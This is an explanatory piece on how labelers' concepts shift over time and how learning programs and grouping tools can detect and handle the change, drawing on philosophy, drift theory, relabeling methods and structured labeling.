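Schroeder and colleagues compared separate groups, so they did not observe anyone changing a label. Some of the shift may have been useful, since a person working through 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment can't separate such reminders from deference to the model. It does show that confidence is a poor guide, because people who saw suggestions generally reported understanding the task better, but their failure rate on simple check questions did not change significantly. An AI agent that proposes labels to its user could shift the user's concept in the same way.

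### Signs that favor refinement

Four signs make it more likely that a changed label reflects a refined concept. Researchers have tested some of them only in part.

One sign of a refined concept is that the person can state a reason for the change. "I now count every member of the cat family" is more convincing than "it looked right this time", because anyone can check the rule against the person's other labels. That check is needed because people can also invent a reason to defend a mistake. Abercrombie and colleagues found that outside experts' explanations did not match the pattern of unstable labels, but they did not ask the labelers themselves.

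If the reason for changing a concept is real, it should also apply to earlier items. A collector who now counts the whole cat family should go back and accept the lions and leopards they had rejected, but still reject the tin of cat food. Several participants in the EvalGen study went back and changed earlier grades to fit a new standard without being told to, but the study did not test whether those revisions were more reliable than other changes.

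Stability on a later retest has the most related evidence of any sign of refinement, although most studies stop after two sessions. Two sessions can show a change, but a third is needed to show whether the new label holds. If the April label was a slip, the collector will probably return to the March label in May. The May session should use the original mix of clear and borderline pictures so that any effect of rarity can fade. Shvets collected three readings of each myth, and the labels kept changing. Even a stable label can mislead if the person remembers it, as when an EvalGen participant repeated a grade they no longer believed in to stay consistent.

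The most direct check is to show the person both labels and ask which one they endorse, preferably without saying which is newer. Someone who made a mistake should recognize it, and someone who refined the concept should choose the newer label and be able to defend it. If they think either label would do, the item is still an edge case for them. Consistency studies are usually designed to prevent this comparison. Zamaraeva and colleagues disguised their repeated items, and *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* hid the earlier labels. That keeps people from copying their old answers, but these studies therefore can't show which answer people would have stood by.

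## Is there a fixed boundary to find?

Asking a collector which of two conflicting labels they endorse assumes that they have a better answer than "either". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people always have one. According to the reporting view, the collector already has a settled concept of a cat and sometimes misreports it, so asking more or better questions will recover it. According to the construction view, the collector partly forms the judgment when asked. According to the open-texture view, the concept gives no answer for some pictures until the collector decides. The experiments so far do not clearly distinguish between the three views.

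*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review of research on choice, retells a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire holds the reporting view, since he admits that he can be wrong about something real. The third is closer to the other two views.

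### A settled concept, imperfectly reported

*Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) defends the traditional theory that people store concepts in long-term memory as fixed units. On this theory, thought is flexible because people use the same concepts in many ways. The collector who changed their answer about the lynx could have had the same concept of a cat throughout and been in a different mood the second time.

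If that is right, asking several times should recover the concept. Suppose the collector's concept includes lynxes, but the collector wrongly rejects them 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of nine answers will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the collector is equally likely to accept or reject the lynx, the majority of nine answers is also equally likely to go either way.

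However, an even split does not refute the reporting view. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) gives the example of a threshold for "tall" that varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm would then count as tall 16% of the time, one of 180 cm 50% of the time, and one of 185 cm 84% of the time. Someone with a fixed threshold of 180 cm who misjudged heights by similar amounts would produce the same percentages.

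Giving people the heights in writing would help separate these explanations, because they wouldn't have to judge height by eye. The students who changed their minds about bookends in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study were reading words, so poor eyesight can't explain why they did, although they may have imagined different bookends each time.

Some philosophers hold that even "tall" has an exact boundary, which speakers don't know. Égré calls this controversial and thinks a combination of open meaning and imperfect knowledge describes vague words better. Even if an exact boundary exists, it would be of little use in labeling, because asking the collector again won't reveal a boundary the collector doesn't know.

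### Judgments made when someone asks

Slovic argues that people often have no "master list" of preferences to consult. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. In one typical pair of bets, both were worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

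People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. If people were reporting stored values, choosing and pricing should have put the bets in the same order.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result but could not eliminate the reversals. In a later experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed only 10% of reversals to circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and the other 90% to differences between choosing and pricing. One explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention to the size of a money prize. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and dinners.

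Reversals did eventually disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But losing money whenever they were inconsistent gave people a reason to become consistent, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. The result therefore doesn't settle whether practice helped people discover what they had wanted all along, as a defender of the reporting view could say.

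Choosing between bets differs from labeling, and Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The collector could run a comparable test by labeling pictures one at a time and later picking the better example of a cat from pairs. If they accept the leopard and reject the cartoon, but then pick the cartoon over the leopard, their ordering depends on which question they are answering. The hate speech experiment is a reason to expect some dependence of this kind, because people's judgments of the same tweets changed with the order of two questions.

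The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made a similar argument about categories in a 1987 chapter, *The instability of graded structure*. He had people rate how typical items were of a category, then rate them again later. According to a 2012 summary on the blog *Academic Logbook*, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more. Ratings by two different people correlated at only about 0.5.

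Ratings also changed with the situation. American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, but chose swans and peacocks when asked to take a Chinese one. Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation of 0.80, which leaves most of the ordering intact. Scott points out that most of the changes concerned moderately typical items, whose ratings have the most room to vary. People were more consistent when they ranked the items instead of rating them. Scott also argues that "bird from a Chinese point of view" is a separate concept that the students made up for the task, so their answers don't show that their concept of a bird changed.

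Scott accepts that people may build some concepts on the spot, such as "things to save from a burning house". Barsalou called these ad hoc categories, and the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* reports that some researchers now apply the term to all concepts. Labeling categories like "suspicious transaction" and "good summary" seem more like "things to save from a burning house" than like "bird", because someone created them for a particular purpose. Even if Scott is right about birds, labelers may be building many of their categories on the spot.

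Scott also ran an experiment in which one group of 32 students rated items in a booklet of lists, each headed by a category name. Another group of 31 saw items one at a time on a screen, mixed at random from ten categories. If people worked out what a category meant from the rest of the list, mixing the items should have changed their ratings. But the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 in the four categories they shared. In the other six, the mixed group's averages correlated at 0.81 to 0.97 with ratings the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975.

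This shows that many people share a stable idea of which items are typical, but it is weaker evidence about any one person. Group averages can agree closely even when individuals don't. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, about the level in Scott's mixed group for the shared categories, the averages of two groups of 31 should correlate at about 0.95. Each person in that group also saw the items in a different random order, so order effects would largely cancel out in the average. Scott did not have anyone rate the items twice.

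People in the mixed group agreed less with each other about "fish" and "animal" than people with booklets did. Scott attributes this to both words being ambiguous ("fish" can be a creature or a food), which left the mixed group unsure which meaning to use. On this account, the concepts stayed fixed, and the other items on the page helped people choose between them. Even if that is right, someone collecting labels still has the practical problem that the labels depend on the surrounding pictures.

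The construction view has its own weakness, which is that Barsalou's theory is compatible with almost any behavior, as the *Academic Logbook* summary objects. If concepts are temporary, any change in people's answers can be attributed to a change in the situation, and stable answers to the lack of one. The research on bets is more convincing here, because Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted which way people's answers would reverse before they ran the experiments.

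### Cases nobody has decided

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither how people have used the word so far nor any other fact settles whether the word applies.

Waismann also used a cat as his example. He imagined finding one in the next room that purred when patted, but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. It might be a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties. People's past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle the question, because they have never had to classify such an animal.

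Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "tall" more precise by agreeing on a height, such as 183.5 cm. They can't remove open texture this way, because they can't foresee every case their rule would have to cover. A definition lists some features, but anyone describing a real thing can always add another detail, and that detail may matter. A collector who settles on "photographs of living domestic cats" has dealt with the leopard, the cartoon and the tin, but not with a computer-generated image that looks exactly like a photograph.

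Some cases of open texture that were once imaginary are now real. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother", an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Once one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it, people could no longer assume that one woman did all three. Shapiro and Roberts say a community can respond by deciding whether the word applies in the new cases, letting it take on more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

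One objection is that science can settle such questions. Waismann thought that "gold" had open texture too, since someone might discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers reply that "gold" refers to whatever shares gold's underlying nature, so scientists could find out whether the new substance qualifies. Similarly, a geneticist might be able to help determine whether the gigantic cat is still a cat.

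Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature comes divided into such kinds, but they point out that people also classify for other purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have reason to group them with oranges. Similarly, zoologists have already placed leopards in the cat family, but that doesn't settle whether the collector should include them in a collection of pets.

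Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Even if people wouldn't know what to call the gigantic cat, the word's meaning might still settle whether it applies. Likewise, a labeler may hesitate because the concept doesn't settle the case or because the labeler doesn't know how it does.

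In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applies similar ideas to rules, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Cars belong to the rule's "core of settled meaning", while bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in a "penumbra of debatable cases". The rule does not settle the cases in the penumbra, so whoever applies it has to decide them. In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert finds significant similarities between this account and Rosch's theory of prototypes, on which categories form around typical examples.

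In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, which leaves gaps in their aims as well as in their wording. They banned cars to keep the park peaceful, but if they never imagined an electric toy car, they haven't decided how much peace to give up for the children who would enjoy one. When someone does decide, the rule's aim becomes more definite. The collector's aim may have become more definite in the same way when they saw a leopard and decided that the collection was about pets.

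*Legal Theory*, a set of law school readings, pairs Hart's 1958 argument with a reply by Lon Fuller, who stressed that judges should interpret rules in light of their purpose. Purpose settles some unforeseen cases. If the park rule existed only to prevent exhaust fumes, the electric toy car would be allowed. But a purpose can also leave cases unsettled, since two reasonable park keepers could balance quiet against children's fun differently. Hart did not think such decisions had to be arbitrary. People can compare a new case with the clear ones and defend the resemblances they rely on.

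### What each view predicts

The views differ on what should happen when a person is asked about an edge case again, sees the cases in a different order, or has time to think.

| | Asking again | Changing the order | Time to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting view | Answers scatter around one label, which a majority reveals | Order causes errors, which cancel out over many shuffles | People arrive at the same label whatever order they saw |
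| Construction view | Answers hold while the question and setting stay the same | Recent cases influence each answer | People give better reasons, but different prompts can lead to different answers |
| Open-texture view | Answers may vary until the person decides, then hold if they keep to the decision | Early decisions can become precedents with lasting effects | People reach a decision, but could reasonably have reached another |

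Asking people the same question repeatedly does little by itself to distinguish the three views, since all of them allow answers to edge cases to vary. Short-term order effects don't help much either. As blue dots became rare, people applied "blue" to a wider range of dots. This fits the construction view, but a defender of the reporting view can call it a bias.

A better test would randomly divide collectors into two groups, and show one group a tame leopard on a sofa before any wild leopards, and the other the wild leopards first. Everyone would then review all their labels, give reasons and make any changes they wanted. A month later, they would label new pictures of the same kinds in a different order.

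The difference between the groups should fade under the reporting view, while under the construction view the new labels should depend mainly on the new order. A lasting difference would favor the open-texture view, because it would suggest that people had used their first decisions as precedents, although they might also have stuck to them out of habit. People's reasons would help distinguish these explanations, since someone following a precedent should be able to explain why the new picture resembles the old one.

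### How much stays in doubt

Most items are never in doubt, so the leopard doesn't show that "cat" has no boundary at all. If 950 of 1,000 pictures are obvious, the three views lead to the same labels for those 950. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argues that general words would be useless for communication without familiar cases that people agree on. He complains that legal theorists tend either to ignore uncertainty in rules or to exaggerate it.

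The amount of uncertainty also depends on the subject. Hart thought a rule against killing had only a fringe of open texture, because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and lawmakers can state exceptions such as self-defense fairly simply. Situations that call for "reasonable care" vary so much that the law sets a broad standard and leaves courts to work out what it requires. Labeling tasks vary in the same way, from "photograph of a bicycle," which is more like the rule against killing, to "good summary," which is more like reasonable care.

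Definitions can also settle with use. In the project on archive pages, the two annotators' agreement seems to have risen as their categories stabilized. Because of open texture, a new case could always upset a definition, but it may not turn up soon. The collector can safely ignore unlikely cases, such as a cat that comes back from the dead, until one occurs.

People who say that a concept has no boundary may mean that it has none yet. The collector who has never thought about cartoons has a concept like this. Asking them repeatedly for a quick answer mostly measures their hesitation. If they think it through and decide once, that decision can also settle how they label later cartoons.

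A concept can also have several acceptable boundaries. The collector could include only pets or the whole cat family, and neither choice would be a mistake. Égré describes this kind of permissible disagreement over words like "old". A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old may disagree about the age at which someone becomes old. People can also disagree about which features matter and how much weight to give each. Learning more about leopards won't settle the collector's choice, though the purpose of the collection might. Someone who switches between two acceptable boundaries will label cases inconsistently, even if each label is reasonable on its own.

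Some boundaries never settle, either because new kinds of cases keep arriving or because the collector's aims keep changing. In the first situation, the collector has to make new decisions even though the old ones hold. In the second, the same leopard moves in and out of the category. Mixing some old pictures into each new batch helps the collector tell which is happening. If the old pictures keep their labels, the concept is growing to cover new material, and the collector can leave the earlier work alone. If their labels keep changing after careful thought, the collector can use further questions to find the current boundary but not to predict where it will be next month.

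## What goes wrong when a learner assumes the boundary never moves?

Asking more questions does not always reveal that a boundary has moved. Suppose an email program scores every message for urgency from 0 to 100 and has to learn the lowest score at which its user wants a notification. The user's cutoff is 60. The program searches by bisection, asking about the middle of the remaining range and using each answer to rule out about half of it. Seven answers would be enough to find any cutoff that did not move.

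The user doesn't want a notification for the first message, which scores 50, but wants one for the second, which scores 75. The third scores 62 and is from the landlord about a burst pipe. The user wants a notification for it, which fits a cutoff of 60, but also realizes how bad it would be to miss messages like this one and lowers the cutoff to 40.

| Message's score | User's answer | Cutoffs the program still considers |
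|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 51 to 100 |
| 75 | Yes | 51 to 75 |
| 62 (user lowers the cutoff to 40) | Yes | 51 to 62 |
| 56 | Yes | 51 to 56 |
| 53 | Yes | 51 to 53 |
| 51 | Yes | 51 |

The program settles on 51, so the user will miss every message that scores from 40 to 50. Five of the six labels are right by the user's present standard, and the "no" at 50 was right when the user gave it. Concept evolution does damage here even without producing the inconsistent labels that concerned Kulesza and colleagues. A user whose cutoff had always been 51 would have given the same six answers, so nobody could distinguish the two users by their labels alone. A tool that picks the definition that best fits all past labels would also pick 51, and an AI agent that stored 51 as a standing rule would keep applying it.

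The program would have found the new cutoff if the change had been smaller. If the user had lowered it only to 55, it would still have been in the range under consideration. Each answer shrinks that range, so a late change is more likely to put the cutoff outside it than an early one. The only sign of a problem is the unbroken run of yeses after the second question. If the cutoff was equally likely to be anywhere from 51 to 75, such a run would happen only one time in 25, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

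### Why methods for random errors miss the change

Many methods for handling bad labels assume that errors are random. If they are, a developer can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer, remove labels that clash with those of similar items, or collect more labels until the errors average out. None of these methods helps the email program. The user meant their answer about the message at 50, so asking three times would have produced three noes. No label clashes with those of similar messages, and additional labels would come from around 51, where the program is already right. Screening out careless labelers would not help either, because this user was not careless. Chang and colleagues found such screening ineffective when people interpret a concept differently.

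A search that allows for wrong answers does better, at least in this example. Suppose the program gives each answer a 10% chance of being wrong and starts with every cutoff from 1 to 100 equally likely. After the same six answers, 51 is still the most likely single cutoff, nine times as likely as 40. But the cutoffs from 1 to 50 have a combined probability of about 81%, because each of them fits the answers if one "no" was a mistake. The next question would be about a message at around 31, and the search would soon get close to 40.

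This works because only one label is out of date. Suppose the user had also said no to messages at 42, 45 and 48 before the change. A cutoff of 40 would then require four wrong answers. The program would treat these as independent errors, although one change of mind explains them all, and would calculate that 40 is 6,561 times (nine to the fourth power) less likely than 51. All the cutoffs up to 42 together would have a probability below 1%, so the program would have little reason to ask about that region again.

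Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues explain in *Active learning with drifting streaming data* that active learning tends to select items near the current boundary, which leaves a program with little information about changes farther away.

### Tracking a concept that drifts slowly

Theorists have worked out how fast a concept can change before a learner loses track of it. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, compare the learner to a Rip van Winkle who wakes up regularly. Each time, he sees one randomly drawn item, predicts its label, learns the right answer and goes back to sleep. The concept may change slightly while he sleeps.

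Helmbold and Long measure the change by the probability, Δ, that the old and new concepts disagree about a random item. If urgency scores are evenly spread, moving the cutoff from 60 to 59 gives a Δ of about 1%. The goal is to keep the learner's probability of a wrong prediction below some level ε. How hard this is also depends on how complicated the possible concepts are. They measure this by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, d, which is the largest number of items that the available concepts can label in every possible combination. For a single cutoff, d is 1, because a cutoff can be set to accept or reject any one message, but no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two messages and reject the higher-scoring one.

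Their method keeps only the most recent examples, a constant times (d/ε) × log(1/ε) of them, and predicts with the concept that disagrees with the fewest. It succeeds if the drift per example is at most a constant times ε² / (d × ln(1/ε)).

The formula reflects a trade-off in how many past examples the learner uses. It needs roughly d/ε examples to learn a concept to within ε. If the concept drifts by Δ with each example, it moves by about Δ × d/ε over that many examples, and this total must also stay below ε. Δ can therefore be at most about ε²/d, so a learner that wants half as many errors can tolerate only about a quarter as much drift.

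No other method could do much better. Helmbold and Long prove that for two standard families of concepts, no algorithm can tolerate drift above a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. They explain the idea with a water truck that drives slowly down a dusty road and may or may not be spraying. Someone picks random points on the road and has to guess whether each is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry, but the guess about the first point picked behind it is no better than a coin toss. Adding more trucks on more roads increases the number of these chance guesses, and so the number of expected mistakes.

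This theory doesn't cover the email user's change, because moving the cutoff from 60 to 40 changes the right answer for about 20% of messages in one step, and the theorem requires every step to be small. Helmbold and Long note that if the concept can move by more than ε at every step, no method can keep errors below ε (for any ε under one third). A single jump is less serious, because their method would recover once its memory held only examples from after the change, but the theorem does not limit the errors it makes before then. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) extends the theory to cases where the mix of items also changes, but still assumes that both changes are slow.

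The theory also assumes that examples arrive at random. Random messages would eventually include one at 45, and the user's "yes" would expose the problem. The bisection program selects which messages the user labels, and it never selects one at 45.

### Forgetting, weighting and asking again

Forgetting old labels would let the email program correct its cutoff. If it kept only the last five answers, the "no" at 50 would drop out after the sixth question, and the program would have to search below 51 again. Questions at 25, 38, 45, 42, 40 and 39 would then lead it to the right cutoff. But it would keep repeating such searches for a user who never changed their mind. Forgetting can also discard the only labels for rare cases, such as a collector's year-old decision about the tin of cat food, which may still be right.

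A program can also keep old labels but give recent ones more weight. Suppose it has 300 labels on random messages from before the change. If all labels count equally, the best-fitting cutoff will stay near 60 until the new labels outnumber the old ones, which takes 301 of them. If each label loses 2% of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the new labels outweigh the old after 35. Helmbold and Long suggested gradually decreasing weights as a possible improvement on their method, but left open how much they would help. They would not help in the bisection example, because weights matter only when no cutoff fits every label, and a cutoff of 51 fits all six.

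The easiest remedy here is to ask an old question again. If the user now says yes to a message at 50, the program can see that the answer has changed. One changed answer could be a slip, so the program should also ask about a message at, say, 45. A second yes would be hard to explain as a slip at 50, and the program could then search below 45 for the new cutoff.

This works well because the change was a simple shift of the cutoff. If the user had instead decided that newsletters never deserve a notification, asking again about 50 would reveal this only if that message happened to be a newsletter. Random questions can catch more kinds of change, but they are less efficient. Each has about an 11% chance of landing between 40 and 50, so the program would need about 20 of them for a 90% chance of finding the error. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) report in *Active Learning with Evolving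 Streaming Data* that their strategies for choosing questions react well to unexpected changes anywhere among the items. They studied changes in data streams, not in a labeler's mind, but both can happen among items the program no longer asks about.

The last option is to relabel selectively. If the user says "notify me from 40 up", the program can change the label at 50 to "yes" and keep the other five. This requires knowing what kind of change has happened, which can be difficult. *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (2021) studies classifiers whose categories form a hierarchy, and describes how a new "is a kind of" relation between two concepts can be mistaken for separate changes to each, which leads to systematic errors. For example, when the cat collector starts accepting leopards, they may have decided that leopards are a kind of cat, or only that tame ones qualify. The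 program should relabel every old leopard picture only in the first case.

### Label new items or relabel old ones?

Someone who has changed their categories and can add only a fixed number of new labels has to choose between relabeling old examples and labeling new ones. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* compared the two options. In its largest image classification test, a program first learned to sort 50,000 nature photographs into 123 broad biological groups called orders. The task then changed to identifying 810 species. The researchers could add only 50,000 species labels, so they could either label the old photographs by species or label 50,000 new ones and leave the old ones with only their orders.

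Choosing between new photographs and relabeled ones made little difference by itself. Training on the species labels gave 73.6% accuracy with new photographs and 71.3% with relabeled ones. When the researchers trained from scratch instead of building on the earlier classifier, the two accuracies were nearly equal (65.7% and 65.8%).

Labeling new photographs had a large advantage once the researchers also used the old labels. Even a label that gives only the order rules out every species in the other 122 orders. During training, the program added up its probabilities for all the species in the labeled order and learned to make that total high. It also predicted a species for each old photograph, choosing only from species in the labeled order. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, almost the same as the 84.5% from giving all 100,000 photographs species labels, which takes twice the budget.

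The paper concludes that developers should always label new data. That advice suits categories that split, because their old labels stay true. But the email user's "no" at 50 is now false, so training on it would teach the program the old cutoff.

The researchers also assumed that labeling a new item costs the same as relabeling an old one, and left out the cost of finding new items. The gains were smaller on street scenes from Mapillary, a real dataset whose makers had merged some categories and split others. The score (a measure of how well the predicted and true regions of an image overlap) rose only from 30.4 to 31.4, compared with 31.7 when everything had new labels. Using the relationships between old and new categories was no better on its own than training on both sets of labels.

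### Relabeling only what a revision affects

In August 2026, Lamaakal published a method for updating labels after a written definition changes. The method first lists the conditions that differ between the old and new definitions. It then looks up each old label's provenance, a record of the conditions that led to that label.

Simple logic shows that many labels still hold after a definition changes. If a bank flags all foreign transactions as well as all large ones, lowering the threshold for "large" leaves every foreign transaction flagged. If a rule requires two conditions and a transaction fails the one that hasn't changed, it still fails the rule. The program sets such records aside and applies the new definition to the rest. Where the definition gives an exact answer, the program changes the label automatically. Where the answer depends on missing information or expert judgment, people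 review a small selection of the ambiguous records. Finally, the program updates the classifier with the revised labels, plus a sample of unchanged ones so that the classifier stays accurate on those too.

Lamaakal tested the method on four collections, ranging from 169,343 scientific papers to 6.4 million simulated mobile payments. The revisions changed thresholds, added or removed conditions, swapped "and" for "or", or altered conditions about relationships between records. These are some of the average results:

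| Approach | Old records reprocessed | Affected records found | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old classifier | 0% | 0% | 82.7% | 0 s |
| Use the most recent records | 20.0% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 389 s |
| Recheck random records | 14.7% | 71.1% | 88.8% | 210 s |
| Recheck the most uncertain records | 14.7% | 79.0% | 90.1% | 226 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 14.7% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 179 s |
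| Relabel everything and retrain | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 993 s |

The method came within half a percentage point of full relabeling while reprocessing about a seventh of the records. Some of the other figures are puzzling. A random 14.7% of records should contain about 14.7% of the affected ones, not the reported 71.1%, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the method finds them. The times for the four separate collections also average about 894 and 120 seconds, not the reported 993 and 179. The method is clearly faster than relabeling everything, but how much faster is uncertain.

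Lamaakal proves that the method finds every affected record if a program can evaluate the definition exactly and the provenance is complete. The tested version found 94.6%, and Lamaakal acknowledges that the guarantee can fail when provenance is compressed or approximate. On average 10.8% of records were affected, so in a collection of 100,000, nearly 600 would keep an outdated label. Without the step that certifies records as safe, the method found 98.4% of affected records, so some of the certificates must have been wrong. Skipping that step meant reprocessing 38.9% of the collection.

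For ambiguous records, the experiments compared ways of choosing which ones to ask about, using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every category equal weight. With 32 labels, choosing uncertain records from the ambiguous group scored 89.2%, choosing them from the whole collection scored 85.8%, and choosing at random scored 83.5%. Eight well-chosen labels scored 86.9%, which was better than 32 from the whole collection. But the paper describes no human annotators, and people would probably label ambiguous records less consistently.

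The method also saves less work as revisions get broader. When a revision affected 90% of records, it took nearly as long as relabeling everything. When 80% of the records under review needed human judgment, four labels gave a macro-F1 of only 82.5%, and reaching 88.4% took 64 labels.

Keeping earlier versions of a definition helps if people return to one. In a test where the definition changed twice and then reverted to the original, the method reused its stored work and reached 90.6% accuracy, close to the original 91.5%. A collector who drops leopards and later readmits them could benefit similarly, but only if they had written down each version. The email user never told the program that the cutoff had moved, so the program would have no revision to compare.

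## How do grouping tools help people postpone and revise decisions?

When the person collecting cat pictures decides that leopards no longer count, a program can correct the old labels only if there is a record of which pictures show leopards. The labels "cat" and "not cat" don't provide one. Grouping tools let people create this record as they label, by keeping similar cases together in a named group. The collector can put every leopard picture in one group, decide later whether leopards count as cats, and then change all their labels in one step.

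### Structured labeling

Kulesza and colleagues introduced this method in 2014 and called it structured labeling. According to *IWML Lecture 5*, University of Cambridge course notes on interactive machine learning, the researchers' tool divides the screen into three areas, "yes", "no" and "could be". People can create groups inside each area and organize the items as much or as little as they like.

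The collector might begin by dragging tabbies into a "yes" group named "pets". The first leopard and the first cartoon each go into a new group under "could be". Fifty pictures later, there are nine leopards. Looking at them together, the collector decides the collection is about pets and drags the whole group to "no", which changes nine labels. Two turn out to be tame leopards on sofas, so the collector splits them off and returns them to "could be". The collector also merges "cartoons" with "drawings", having found no reason to treat them differently.

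Amershi attributes the benefit to names, which remind people what they decided, and groups, which keep those decisions on the screen. A collector who meets a tenth leopard can see what they decided about the other nine. Someone who returns to the task after four weeks, as the nine machine learning experts did, would still see their earlier decisions.

The "could be" area can hold pictures that are doubtful for different reasons. The Cambridge notes distinguish an example that is hard to place from a category whose boundary is imprecise. A learning program may treat the two alike, but they differ greatly for the person labeling. A blurred animal that may be a tabby or a fox needs a better photograph, while a sharp picture of a leopard needs a decision about the concept. Some items, such as corrupted files, are impossible to rate, and according to the notes, labeling suffers if the tool has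 no place for them. Separate groups keep these problems apart, which a single "unsure" button can't do.

### How the tool suggests a group

Kulesza and colleagues also built an assisted version. It marks a recommended group for the current item with a yellow star and a short animation, and summarizes each group's contents below the name the user gave it. It also shows similar items that are still waiting, so a collector who sees a dozen more leopards coming can tell that a new group is probably worth making.

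A patent on the method, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists ways to calculate the recommendation. One is to weight the words on a web page by term frequency and inverse document frequency, so that a word counts more the more often it appears on the page and the fewer other pages contain it. Among pages that might be about gardening, "plant" would count for little and "admission" for a lot. Cosine similarity then compares the weighted words of two pages, giving 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

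The program also needs a way to compare a page with a whole group. Under the shortest-link rule, only the group member most similar to the page matters. Suppose a new page has a similarity of 0.9 to one of the five pages in "botanical gardens", 0.1 to the other four, and 0.5 to every page in "seed shops". The shortest-link rule recommends "botanical gardens", because 0.9 is the highest single value. A rule that used averages would recommend "seed shops", because its average is 0.5 and that of "botanical gardens" is 0.26.

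The shortest-link rule can therefore build a group like a chain, in which each member resembles its neighbor but the two ends have little in common. A collector who accepted every suggestion could start with a tabby, add a wildcat and then a lynx, and end up with a leopard among the pets. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* names limited transparency as the main downside of structured labeling. A star on a group doesn't show the user whether the match is based on one page in the group or on all of them.

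### What the lab study found

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study that compared traditional labeling with the two structured versions. When people could use groups, they revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently, and they preferred grouping to the traditional tool. The differences in revisions, consistency and number of groups were each statistically significant (p < 0.04).

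The number of groups differed partly because the traditional tool offers only its fixed categories, but the difference does show that people chose to use groups when they didn't have to. Consistency rose along with the number of revisions, so many of the revisions probably brought similar items into line with each other. Without the rise in consistency, the extra revisions could have been a sign of indecision.

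Consistent labels can still be wrong. The assisted version could even lead people to repeat the same mistake if they accept suggested groups as readily as crowdworkers accepted GPT-4's suggested themes in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### Labeling the parts of a concept

People can label items by group instead of "yes" or "no". Simard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping botanical gardens as a sub-concept of gardening. The label "page about a botanical garden" stays true when the labeler's idea of gardening changes, and a separate rule can specify which sub-concepts count as gardening.

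Each sub-concept can be included in the category or left out, so each one doubles the number of possible boundaries. Someone who has sorted pictures into six groups (pets, leopards, lions, cartoons, toys and tins) can choose among 2⁶, or 64, boundaries without relabeling any pictures. The same collection could be used to illustrate pet food or a guide to the cat family.

Amershi points out that the groups also contain information about a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pictures includes 40 cartoon cats, all of which the collector accepts. A classifier that rejects every cartoon and gets everything else right will score 96% overall but 0% on the cartoon group.

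However, sub-concepts also have edge cases. A palace with famous grounds may or may not be a botanical garden, and Waismann's argument about open texture applies to that term as much as to "gardening". Dividing a concept helps most when its parts are clearer than the whole, or when doubtful cases get the same label whichever group they are in. For example, a labeler who excludes both palaces and botanical gardens doesn't need to decide which group the palace belongs to.

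The labeler also has to think of the right sub-concepts, and someone who has never seen a page about a botanical garden is unlikely to create one for it. Structured labeling makes this easier because people can add a group when the first such page appears, and they then need to recheck only the pages they have already labeled.

### Letting a crowd find the groups

A paid worker labeling a picture of a leopard can't know whether the client, whom researchers call the requester, would include it in the category. Chang and colleagues built the grouping tool Revolt in 2017 so that workers could pass this decision back to the requester in a usable form.

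In Revolt, several workers label the same item, and if they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, they explain their votes. One might write that a leopard belongs to the cat family, and another that it isn't a pet. After reading each other's explanations, the workers sort the disputed items into named categories, such as "big cats". The requester then decides which categories count. Nobody has to write detailed guidelines beforehand, because the disagreements show which cases the guidelines would have had to cover.

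Chang and colleagues tested Revolt on eight labeling tasks. Its labels were more accurate on all eight than those of workers without guidelines, and more accurate on six than those of workers with full guidelines.

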